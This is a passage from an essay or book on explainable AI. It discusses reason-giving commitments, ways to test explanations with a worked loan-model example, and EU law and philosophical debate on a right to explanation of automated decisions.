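So far the question has been whether a self-explanation is a true report. The philosopher Robert Brandom offers a different standard, on which giving a reason means taking on a commitment. A speaker who makes a claim becomes answerable for it and for what follows from it. Other people keep score of the speaker's commitments and whether the speaker is still entitled to them. The speaker can lose that entitlement when an incompatible claim comes up.

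What follows from a claim depends on what else is true. In Brandom's example, "it's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry. Speakers are therefore often committed to more than they realise. If the lender's model says that it refused an applicant because their debt was more than half their income, it is committed to counting the same proportion against other applicants, unless it can point to a difference.

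Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to a conversation with Claude Sonnet. The model argued against banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, partly because they give lonely people "genuine comfort", and recommended regulation instead. Muhammad first made it reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that these were serious problems but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media without banning it. It never explained why this kind of exploitation called for regulation rather than a ban.

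Muhammad then told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model replied that this would contradict its earlier claim about comfort and weaken its case against a ban. But it used only conditional phrases like "if the data showed", and never said that the claim had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise a view than at revising its own.

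That seems harsh, since Muhammad invented the studies for the test. A sensible person who hears of a surprising finding from a stranger may well answer "if that's true, I was wrong", and we wouldn't say they had failed to give reasons. Muhammad considers the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that human lapses happen within a practice that can correct them. Others can remind a person of what they said, and the person can treat the correction as binding from then on. In Muhammad's view, nothing comparable binds Claude, and the reader supplies the continuity between its answers.

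A fairer test would use facts that the model can check and track its later decisions. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and gives as its reason that their debt is more than half their income. A tester then shows it the file of someone it approved the day before, whose debt was also more than half their income (0.5 against 0.8). The model can change one of the decisions, withdraw its reason or point to a relevant difference between the applicants. The tester then gives it fifty new applications, including some for which the correction should change the result. The model fails if it apologises but continues to decide applications as it did before.

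The tester should also make some bad objections, such as citing an approval that never happened. A model that withdraws its reason after every objection isn't standing by it. Testing with objections matters because consistency alone is too easy to achieve. The original loan formula is perfectly consistent, but it can't defend or withdraw anything when challenged.

GPT-5.2's answers about the swerving car look like a failure of this kind, because it stated a general principle and then broke it. But it gave the two answers in separate runs, and nobody pointed out the conflict to it. Conversely, a model could pass the test with an unfaithful explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku might defend the schoolbook method against every objection, and apply it correctly in writing to fifty new sums, even though it hadn't used that method to get 95.

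A model that passes within one conversation may have no record in the next of what it conceded. Forgetting doesn't release a person from a commitment, and on Brandom's view it is up to others to remind them. The lender could do this for its model by storing each correction and adding it to every new application.

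## How should explanations of AI be designed and tested?

A lender that wants to stand by its explanations has to test them first. Suppose it must choose between two letters to the refused applicant. Letter A gives LIME's narrow formula, which is true near this applicant's case but would lead the applicant to reduce their debt only to 0.366 and be refused again. Letter B says that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 0.6 and a debt of at most 0.35, and refuses everyone else. This simple rule is false, but following it would get this applicant the loan.

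Which letter is better depends on what an explanation is. If it is a true account of a mechanism, the lender should test faithfulness, and letter A is better. If explaining is an act aimed at an audience, someone has to show both letters to applicants and find out what they understood. If an explanation is a tool, it should be judged by the decisions people make with it, and letter B is better. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that researchers have proposed many ways of evaluating explanations without establishing a gold standard, as one would expect if the methods test for different things.

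### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the processes behind the prediction. This is hard to test in a large network, because nobody has an independent list of those processes to compare the explanation with. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found a way to catch some failures without such a list. They tested saliency maps with two "sanity checks":

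- They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned, and made the map again.
- They trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had nothing real to learn about the categories, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

If the map looks much the same after either treatment, it can't be showing what the original network learned. Afroogh and colleagues report that some gradient-based methods failed this test, especially Guided BackProp.

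A lender's letter that named whichever of the applicant's figures was furthest from the average would fail the same test. It wouldn't change if somebody replaced all the loan model's weights with random numbers. SHAP passes, because its shares depend on the weights. If the two weights in the score changed sign, the applicant's shares against the approved applicant would change from −0.3 and −0.8 to +0.3 and +0.8. But the test is weak, since SHAP passes it and you still can't tell from its shares what a higher income would do.

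Another check is to change the conclusion being explained instead of the model. Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a method that produced one map to explain why a picture of a dog might show a husky, and another to explain why it might show a flute. The two maps were almost identical. Both might accurately show which parts of the picture the network used, but neither can explain why it gave one answer rather than the other.

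Researchers also test an explanation by deleting the parts of the input it marks as important and checking whether the model performs worse. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a language model that chose brain-scan protocols for patients. Deleting the words that the attributions highlighted made the model perform much worse, so the attributions passed the test. But experts then found that many of the highlighted words were generic, and that clinically decisive words were often not highlighted. Afroogh and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the model, the attributions or the deletion test.

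The experts may have found a fault in the model rather than in the attributions. Deleting words tests whether the model relies on them, but the experts were judging whether it should. If the model did rely on generic words, the attributions were faithful.

### Sorting measures by speech act

Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *Perlocution vs Illocution*, use Austin's three kinds of speech act to sort existing measures. Theories of explanation can differ in which kind of act they require, and each requirement suggests its own measures. A theory may require only that somebody state something about causes (a locutionary act), that they do so in order to produce understanding (illocutionary), or that the audience actually change its mind in some way (perlocutionary).

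| Explaining as | What the measures look at | Examples | Need human subjects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locutionary act | The content and how well it fits the system | Fidelity, number of rules, stability, diversity of examples | No |
| Illocutionary act | How well the information answers the questions people are likely to have | Degree of Explainability | No |
| Perlocutionary act | Effects on the reader | Usability, trust, satisfaction, curiosity | Yes |

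They think the right choice depends on the setting. Most XAI researchers settle for the first kind of act. They assign legal explanations to the second kind. Teaching needs the third, because a lecture on general relativity that suits a physics student explains nothing to a three-year-old.

The same two researchers had already built software based on Achinstein's theory that explaining requires an intention to make something understandable. Nobody knows how to program such an intention, so *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* replaces it with answering questions the user hasn't asked, which is easier to build. A good lecturer does this at the start of a course, when the students don't yet know enough to ask. The software extracts facts from ordinary documents, links them in a graph, and groups them under standard questions such as why, how, when and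 what for.

More than 60 people took part in the study. They used a credit-approval system, which was a simple neural network with a contrastive explanation method, and a heart-disease predictor, which combined decision trees with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for such models. The researchers compared three ways of explaining these systems:

- A static page presented all the information at once.
- An interactive version answered only "how" and "why" questions, and users couldn't enter their own.
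- A second interactive version answered many more kinds of standard question and also let users type their own.

Answering more questions produced statistically significant improvements in effectiveness, which in usability research means roughly how well people achieve their goals. Satisfaction tended to rise too.

This is good evidence that people get more from software that answers more of their questions, but weaker evidence about illocution. The third version differed from the second in two ways, so comparing them can't separate the benefit of anticipating questions from the benefit of letting people ask. The redefinition also omits the part of Achinstein's theory that distinguished explaining from answering, so a clerk who reads out a very complete set of answers to get rid of a caller would count as explaining.

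*Perlocution vs Illocution* compares results for the same two systems across several studies. Sovrano and Vitali found interactive explainers more usable than enhanced ones that also supplied extra information about the system. But both kinds had the same Degree of Explainability, a score that software computes from the material without asking readers. The conventional explainers that relied on TreeSHAP did worse, despite TreeSHAP's mathematical guarantees.

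So a lender that measured only the information in its letters could miss that readers find them confusing. Sovrano and Vitali think the divergence confirms that the two measures track different speech acts. It does show that they track different things, but the Degree of Explainability measures which answers are available, regardless of what anyone intended by supplying them.

### What happens when people use explanations

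Robert Hoffman and colleagues reviewed XAI systems published from 2019 to 2021. They started with 165 articles and kept 34 systems that met strict criteria, including that a machine had generated the explanations. The review sorted these systems into seven ranked categories, which Afroogh and colleagues list. The lowest category covers explanations that point to surface features of the input. The ones above it cover examples of the system succeeding or failing, accounts of its reasoning, diagnoses of its failures, and tools for exploring it. The highest covers interaction in which the explanation adapts to the user. This category did most to help people make sense of a system, but developers used it least.

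That fits the result for Sovrano and Vitali's interactive explainers. But the review mainly describes what developers had built, so we need other studies to find out whether explanations help people make better decisions.

Asking users what they think is the easiest way to test an explanation, but it seems to be a poor one. In one study, people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones. In another, when the AI was wrong, people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Afroogh and colleagues recommend making users stop and answer questions such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" Users might well rate that design poorly in a satisfaction survey.

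Researchers also use proxy tasks, which are easier to run than real decisions. A common one is to ask people to predict the model's output after reading its explanation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that results on such tasks didn't predict how well people made actual decisions with an AI's help. The loan model suggests a reason, since a loan officer who knows only the rule about the 0.25 gap can predict about 95% of its decisions without being any better at spotting a mistaken refusal.

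Studies of actual decisions have been discouraging. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The AI's bad advice may have caused the drop, but the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, which is what many people want explanations for.

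*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which roughly half of the studies supplied explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. This average can hide differences between tasks, since even an excellent explanation can't help people who already do about as well as the available information allows.

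### How much could an explanation be worth?

Guo and colleagues therefore propose calculating how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. Their method treats the task as a decision problem, with a set of possible actions, an unknown state of the world, and a score for each combination of action and state. For a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease.

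For a loan officer, the state is whether the applicant would repay. Suppose that 60% of applicants would, and that a decision is right if the officer approves somebody who would repay or refuses somebody who wouldn't. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Someone who ignores the applications should approve everybody, and will be right 60% of the time.
2. Suppose an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the facts in an application relate to repayment, would be right 80% of the time. The difference of 20 points is the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most that any explanation could add to decisions made without looking at the applications.
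3. Suppose the officers are already right 75% of the time without explanations, and that an ideal decision-maker who saw only their verdicts could do no better. The remaining 5 points are the human-complementary value.
4. The lender now gives explanations to a random half of the officers. If they are right 76% of the time and the others 75%, the behavioural value is 1 point.

One point looks negligible beside 20, but it is a fifth of what the officers still had to gain.

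The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the task. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker. A tool such as SHAP computes its output from the application and the model's prediction, so the output can't contain anything about the applicant that those two don't. Anyone who expects an explanation to help must therefore think people fail to use all the information in front of them. That is reasonable, but it means developers should be able to say what people are missing.

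Guo and colleagues used the method to re-analyse two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did this poorly on their own, which left plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, and the analysis suggests that the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people had already used. A pilot study without explanations could have shown this in advance.

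The hotel experiment also included heatmaps that highlighted words at random. These raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 10, while the interval for the real heatmaps was 7 to 13. Perhaps any highlighting made people follow the AI's advice more often, which would help if the AI was better at the task than they were. On a purely decision-based view, the random highlighting was nearly as good an explanation as LIME's, but if an explanation must be true, it wasn't an explanation.

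*A Communication-First Account of Explanation (2025)* suggests a way to keep both requirements. It also judges explanations by what the listener knows and has to decide, but it requires the speaker to have an accurate causal model, described in terms of what matters to the listener's decision. Neither of the lender's letters meets this standard, though a shorter one does: "At your income of 0.6, we approve debts of up to 0.35." This is exactly true, and the applicant may be able to change their debt.

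The other drawback of the decision-based view is that somebody has to specify how decisions are scored. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post by Jessica Hullman, explains the framework for general readers, and two of the comments raise good objections. One is that a radiologist who is responsible for the diagnosis may refuse to use a black box, however accurate it is. An explanation could persuade the radiologist to use the system, and might be worth having even if it made individual decisions slightly worse.

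The other commenter imagines a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant for having less job security due to being trans. The officer might grant the loan anyway. If decisions are scored only on repayment, the explanation may have made this one worse, but it also gave the officer a reason to think that repayment isn't all that matters. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover wrongly specified decision problems. Until then, the measure seems safest for tasks where people agree on what a good result is, such as detecting fake reviews.

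### Explanations as hypotheses that could turn out false

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, want researchers to treat XAI's explanations like any other scientific hypothesis. They use the history of scurvy to support this. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled trial that lemons cured the disease, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Some ships carried juice that had lost its effect after being boiled or stored in copper, and some carried West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons. Nobody could explain these failures until researchers identified vitamin C. That explanation also led to a cheap synthetic version of the vitamin.

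Boge and Mosig want XAI to help explain which features of the world make a model's predictions succeed, as well as how the model works. Particle physicists, for example, removed certain physical information from a network's data and found that its performance collapsed. This showed that the network had been using the information, but not how.

An explanation of why a model succeeds is easy to invent. Evolutionary biologists have been accused of telling "just so stories", because with enough effort one can find a use for any trait. An analyst can likewise find a plausible story for almost any heatmap. Boge and Mosig therefore require the explanation to predict the result of a further experiment, and to predict it differently from its rivals. They measure how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E with a formula from the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

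power = [P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)]

The result is 1 if H explains E perfectly, −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E, and 0 if H is irrelevant to E.

The loan model's h2, which lowers the score when income and debt add up to more than 1, is a good candidate for such a test. Suppose there are two explanations of why training produced h2. The first is that people with high incomes and large debts generally repay less often than others with the same surplus of income over debt. The second is that the loan records contain many such people who worked for one firm, which then closed. Both explanations fit the existing records, and the lender thinks they are equally likely.

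The lender then obtains records from a region where the firm had no staff. The chance that people with high totals repay less often there too is 90% if the first explanation is right and 10% if the second is. Suppose they do repay less often. The first explanation's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It would have fallen to 0.1 if they had not, so the first explanation's power is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the second's is −0.8. The evidence favours the first explanation without proving it, which is why Boge and Mosig prefer this approach to Karl Popper's stricter idea of falsification.

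They describe how one group of researchers tested an explanation of a network that detects tumours in images of tissue. An activation map showed which regions the network had relied on. The obvious hypothesis was that these regions contained the tumour, but the network might instead have been picking out bright pixels. The researchers stained the original tissue sample with dyes that reveal tumours, because looking at the image again couldn't settle the question, and found that the stained regions matched the map.

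Boge and Mosig say the staining helped people understand the network but taught them nothing new about cancer. In a second case, a network distinguished two genetic types of tumour, and its heatmaps highlighted the kinds of tissue biologists would expect. But the researchers had used the known biology to interpret the heatmaps, so the match couldn't be an independent test of that biology.

Drug researchers tested whether a general structural feature explains why some molecules act on two biological targets instead of one. They trained programs to recognise such molecules for one pair of targets, then tried the programs on other pairs. The programs typically did no better than guessing, which counts heavily against a general feature. The researchers then used Shapley values to look for features specific to each pair.

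A drawback of this proposal is the extra experiment. A hospital or drug company may be able to afford one, but a lender can't commission a study for every refusal. However, many claims about a model don't need such a study. The lender can test letter A's prediction about a debt of 0.366 by running the loan model once. It needs outside evidence only for claims about borrowers, such as the claim that high totals are dangerous.

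### Certifying the model instead of explaining it

Afroogh and colleagues would stop giving users post-hoc explanations. In their view, experts in the relevant field should test a model's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify the model if it does well enough. Users would then rely on the experts, as patients rely on a doctor and a pharmacist without understanding how a drug works. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades based on clinical tests, although nobody fully understands its mechanism. The proposal includes standard tests for each field, expert review panels, audit trails, and ways for other experts to challenge the results.

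They support it partly with a logical argument against surrogate models. Like Rudin, they hold that if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, there would be no black box left to explain. The surrogate would then be superfluous. If the match is imperfect, explaining how the two models are related takes a third model, then a fourth, and so on in an infinite regress.

The regress doesn't seem to arise. The formula 2·h1 is an incomplete surrogate for the loan model, but we don't need a third model to explain how they are related. The two agree whenever income and debt add up to no more than 1. People often don't know where a surrogate for a large network is reliable. That is a reason to test the surrogate, but it doesn't make the idea of a surrogate contradictory.

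Afroogh and colleagues also consider keeping explanations and having experts check them. They reply that experts who endorse an unfaithful account would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". That would be true if the experts endorsed everything, but a useful check can also lead them to reject an explanation, as the sanity checks of 2018 led researchers to distrust some saliency maps.

The case for certification itself is stronger. Certification tests whether the model's outputs are right, which is what users most need to know, and the evidence that explanations help them judge this is poor. Paracetamol shows that a treatment can be tested and used without a full understanding of how it works, but Lind's trial of lemons shows the risk of doing so. The trial produced just the kind of evidence that certification relies on, yet sailors went on getting scurvy because nobody knew which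 changes to the juice would make it ineffective.

Afroogh and colleagues mention a modern parallel, a model that predicted sepsis by detecting patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a model might pass every test in that hospital and fail in another with different routines. Their proposal allows for this risk by calling for audits in diverse contexts and continued research into how models work. But certifying a model on results alone wouldn't help auditors choose which contexts to try.

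They also admit that certification has drawbacks. Experts have biases and sometimes disagree about values as well as facts. Checking takes time, powerful interests may gain control of the panels, and people without access to certified experts could be disadvantaged.

Lending adds two difficulties. A lender can see whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have, unless it experiments by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. And a certificate describes the model's overall record. If the loan model is right about 90% of applicants, the refused applicant still doesn't know whether they are among the other 10%, or what they could dispute if they are.

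### Explanations for people who can check them

Afroogh and colleagues accept that tools such as LIME and SHAP help find faults in models, and do not want developers to abandon them. They suggest calling this work "model-centered interpretability" so that nobody mistakes the results for explanations of the world. Their review of the evidence finds that XAI has benefited developers more than the users it was meant for.

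Post-hoc methods can be defended as debugging tools because a developer can follow up a false lead with little effort. For instance, the weight LIME gave to the word "Posting" only had to prompt people to check the training data. An explanation used this way can be incomplete or even false, but it has to suggest a test that the developer wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

Guo and colleagues tried to measure this kind of benefit. They trained some networks on data that included toxic comments and others on data without them. A language model, standing in for a human auditor, then used each network's most important internal features to classify it as one kind or the other. The auditor's accuracy didn't improve with one or two features and rose by 4 percentage points with five, although the first three already contained nearly all the useful information. So the explanations contained much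 more information than the auditor used, though a human auditor might use them better or worse.

*Explainable AI needs formalization (2024)* argues that popular explanation methods systematically give importance to inputs unrelated to what the model predicts, which limits their use for diagnosing and correcting models.

In the loan example, suppose some branches add a fee of 0.05 to the debt they record, and that the fee is unrelated to whether people repay. A good model would subtract the fee to recover the real debt. Near the refused applicant, the score would then be 1 + income − 3·(recorded debt − fee). With someone who paid no fee as the baseline, SHAP would give the fee a share of +0.15.

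That share correctly describes the model, but a developer could easily misread it and conclude that the fee makes people better borrowers. A developer who knows it doesn't, and deletes the fee as irrelevant, will make the model worse. They can discover this by retraining the model without the fee and comparing the two versions' predictions on loans neither has seen. An applicant who found the same +0.15 in a letter couldn't run that comparison, and might reasonably ask to pay the fee.

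## Is an explanation owed to a person affected by an AI decision?

EU law gives people a right to some kind of explanation of many automated decisions, so a lender that reserves feature attributions for its developers still can't always reject applicants without explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether people should have such a right and what they would be entitled to hear.

### What European law requires

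The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people ask organisations what they do with data about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), an organisation that makes automated decisions about somebody must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved". This duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

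For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient, although her credit score was good according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least a sufficient statement of why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

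According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A controller that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

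Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* states that the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to reach a decision, must provide it. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The decision must affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

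Suppose the lender buys its scores from another company. The CJEU's ruling requires that company to explain to the applicant how it got a score of 0.1 from their income and debt, while Article 86 requires the lender to explain what part the score played in the refusal. Article 86 can apply even if a loan officer made the final decision, because the draft guidelines described in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) classify a system as high-risk based on its purpose, whether or not humans are involved.

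Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86 or its date. Even so, the article probably gives the refused applicant very little for now. The postponement includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also exempts systems that were on the market or in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every system that private lenders use today. The applicant's best claim for now is therefore under the GDPR.

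### Would attributions or counterfactuals satisfy the court?

If the applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5 received a letter containing only the loan model's formulas, the letter would be the "mere communication of an algorithm" that the CJEU found insufficient, even though the formulas fit on three lines.

The applicant could learn from SHAP's shares of −0.3 for income and −0.8 for debt which data the lender used, but much less about how it used them, because the shares depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Even if the lender named the comparison in its letter, the applicant could not tell what effect a smaller debt would have had. A court would probably find the shares insufficient on their own.

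A counterfactual does better, because "With a debt of 0.35 we would have approved your loan" is just the kind of information the CJEU suggested. But the court suggested it as a way of helping people understand the procedure, and this sentence leaves out that the lender used the applicant's income at all. A fuller letter might read:

> We compared your income with your debt. Your income must exceed your debt by at least 0.25, and by more if the two add up to over 1. Your income needed to exceed your debt by 0.3, but it exceeded it by 0.1. At your income, we would have approved a debt of up to 0.35.

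When the total exceeds 1, the formulas require a difference of 0.25 plus half of the excess. The applicant's total is 1.1, so the required difference is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. This letter would probably satisfy the court because it identifies the data, how the lender used them and what would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" impose a factivity condition, meaning that the explanation must be true. This applicant would get a loan by following the false rule that the lender approves only incomes of at least 0.6 with debts of at most 0.35, but the lender didn't apply that rule. A lender that uses a large network has a harder problem, because an exact account of the network wouldn't be concise, and a concise surrogate would describe principles that the lender applied only approximately. The press release doesn't specify how much approximation a court would accept. Counterfactuals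 are safer in this respect, because the lender can check each one by running the model.

None of these letters explains why the lender should demand a bigger difference from people whose income and debt add up to more than 1, and the ruling doesn't clearly require the lender to explain it. But the CJEU wants people to be able to challenge decisions as well as understand them, and it is hard to challenge a rule without knowing why anyone thinks it is justified.

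### Does the case for a right demand reasons?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor distinguishes between a good case for giving people explanations and a right to them. To establish a right, the case must be strong enough to justify the burden on whoever has to explain. Taylor accepts that there is a good case, because explanations make decisions more transparent, which helps people judge whether they were treated fairly, pursue their own goals, and find out whether a system harms society more widely.

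According to Taylor, an explanation serves these purposes by identifying something that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person asking. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Being told this is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not for one who wants to know whether the bank was fair. A long loan history might be good evidence that a person borrows responsibly, or it might count only because it goes with being well off, in which case the bank is favouring the rich. Taylor thinks the applicant needs to know why loan history made a difference in order to find out which it is.

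This leads Taylor to three problems for a right to explanation. It may be impossible to find out what made the difference in a complex system. The system may also have no more reasons for its decision than a cloud has for raining. And if the first two problems could be solved, institutions would have to reveal far more about their decisions than bank managers were ever required to. Taylor adds that an explanation that exists only in principle doesn't help the actual people who need one.

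The first problem looks manageable for a factor such as loan history. However opaque the model is, the bank can run the application again with a longer history and see whether the result changes. This is much harder when the difference depends on a pattern that nobody can name. The third problem is smaller under EU law than Taylor's argument suggests. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain one assessment to CK and may have to show its secrets to a court, but it doesn't have to tell the public how its business works.

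The second problem is more serious, and it is disputed whether AI systems have reasons. But the mortgage applicant's question can be answered even if they have none. The bank can compare people of similar wealth and check whether those with longer loan histories repay more often. If they do, the bank has a reason to consider loan history. If they don't, loan history is only a proxy for wealth. Either way, the applicant learns a fact about borrowers, and any reason based on that fact belongs to the bank.

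Taylor considers this possibility and calls it having reasons "by proxy". The objection is that companies usually hide their own reasons too. That is often true, but a law can address secrecy, while no law can give a program reasons it doesn't have. Taylor also accepts that if a secretive company became more open, it would be reasonable to ask for its reasons.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions mainly by their outcomes. Taylor models this on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which is about what women face rather than what misogynists think. Likewise, if a lending system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without finding out why it does so. Judging by outcomes works well for wider social harm and for fairness between groups, because both show up in statistics. It is less useful to people pursuing their own goals. A loan applicant can't learn from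 a table of refusal rates whether to pay off their debt or wait for a raise. Taylor admits it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation.

### A general right or a right about certain decisions?

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to the research group MINT's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), they argue that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

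Some loan applicants need something other than an explanation of the decision. If the lender recorded an applicant's debt wrongly, the applicant needs to see the record and have it corrected, which requires no account of the model. If an applicant suspects that the lender discriminates against women, an audit of a thousand decisions will reveal more than a letter about one of them. But an applicant who is wondering whether to pay off some debt does need an explanation of how debt affected the result. The objections to a general right to explanation therefore do not rule out narrower rights, such as Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which covers only listed uses and significant effects.

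Scott Robbins draws the boundary differently in *A misdirected principle with a catch* (2019), arguing that the need for explanation attaches to a decision and not to the system that makes it. The loan model shows the appeal of this view. If the lender's marketing department used the same formulas to choose who receives advertisements, hardly anyone left out would be owed an explanation. A person refused a loan has a much stronger claim to one, equally strong whether the model or a loan officer made the decision.

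On this view, European law makes an odd distinction. An applicant refused by an officer who used no AI gets no explanation under either Article 15(1)(h) or Article 86, although the refusal affects them just as much. An officer can be asked to explain the refusal, and one automated system can make the same mistake in thousands of cases. These are practical reasons for regulating automated decisions first, but they don't show that people refused by an officer are owed less.

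### Is it enough that the system is accurate?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed or expose patients to needless tests.

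*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) discusses two similar arguments. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors are justified in relying on a system if it is reliable, which requires more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it scored well, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality. Maya Krishnan argues that nobody needs explanations to detect discrimination, since the distribution of outcomes reveals it.

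Buijsman sees this as a form of what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. Rawls's example was the criminal trial. No trial procedure always gets the right result, but one that convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough can be just. Individual verdicts are then justified if the court followed the procedure consistently. Likewise, the individual decisions of an AI system would be justified if the system were accurate enough.

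The argument for accepting accurate decisions without an explanation is more convincing in medicine than in lending. A patient wants an accurate diagnosis as much as the doctor does, and so has a good reason to accept one that nobody can explain. The accuracy of a loan decision mostly benefits the lender. Applicants are sometimes better off without a loan they couldn't repay, but someone who is wrongly refused gains nothing from the lender's accuracy with other applicants.

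Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter, but first replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee good ones, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of an AI that was right 86% of the time, and could change their answers. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. People can also rely on a system too much. When 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

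These results count against treating a system's accuracy as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, but they don't yet favour explanations. If outcomes were all that mattered, the obvious remedy for the hotel reviews would be to let the AI decide alone and be right 86% of the time. Buijsman therefore needs a reason to keep a human in charge, such as the legal requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

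Buijsman's argument also needs evidence that explanations help the human using the system. Buijsman acknowledges that attributions and counterfactuals have mostly failed to improve decisions, and thinks this is because they don't give people much understanding of the system. Explanations designed to make an answer easier to check have had more encouraging results. In one study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot whose answers later got worse. Those who had seen only its answers kept relying on it as before, while those who had also seen explanations relied on it less from the start. These results give Buijsman some support, but they come from a few studies of particular tasks.

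Another reply is that explanations help people contest or fix mistakes that come to light after the decision. An applicant may agree that their debt is 0.5 but argue that the lender shouldn't count a short-term loan they will repay next month. They can make this argument only if they know that their debt counted against them, which they can't learn from the model's accuracy. Developers can also repair a system better if they know why it went wrong.

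Buijsman then adds arguments that don't depend on outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present one's interests, navigate a system of rules, and hold people accountable for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if the people who hold it can explain how they use it. On both views, something would be wrong with an unexplained refusal even if explaining it wouldn't have changed any outcome.

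Buijsman's case depends more on this second set of arguments than the paper's title suggests. Buijsman concedes that there would be no objection based on outcomes to an opaque system that led to better results despite all these difficulties. The only objection left would rest on the applicant's claim to have a say in decisions about their own life.

### Using an opaque model without explaining it

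Like Robbins, Buijsman holds that the decision, rather than the system, must be explainable. Buijsman argues that an opaque system can contribute to a decision without appearing in its explanation, and so doesn't conclude that organisations should stop using opaque systems for important decisions.

In one example, a health insurer uses AI to screen claims and automatically pays those that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without help from the AI and approve a sizeable share. An employee therefore makes every decision to reject a claim and can explain it. Another system helps doctors who suspect sepsis by suggesting hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has the disease, so the doctors can base their diagnosis on tests they understand.

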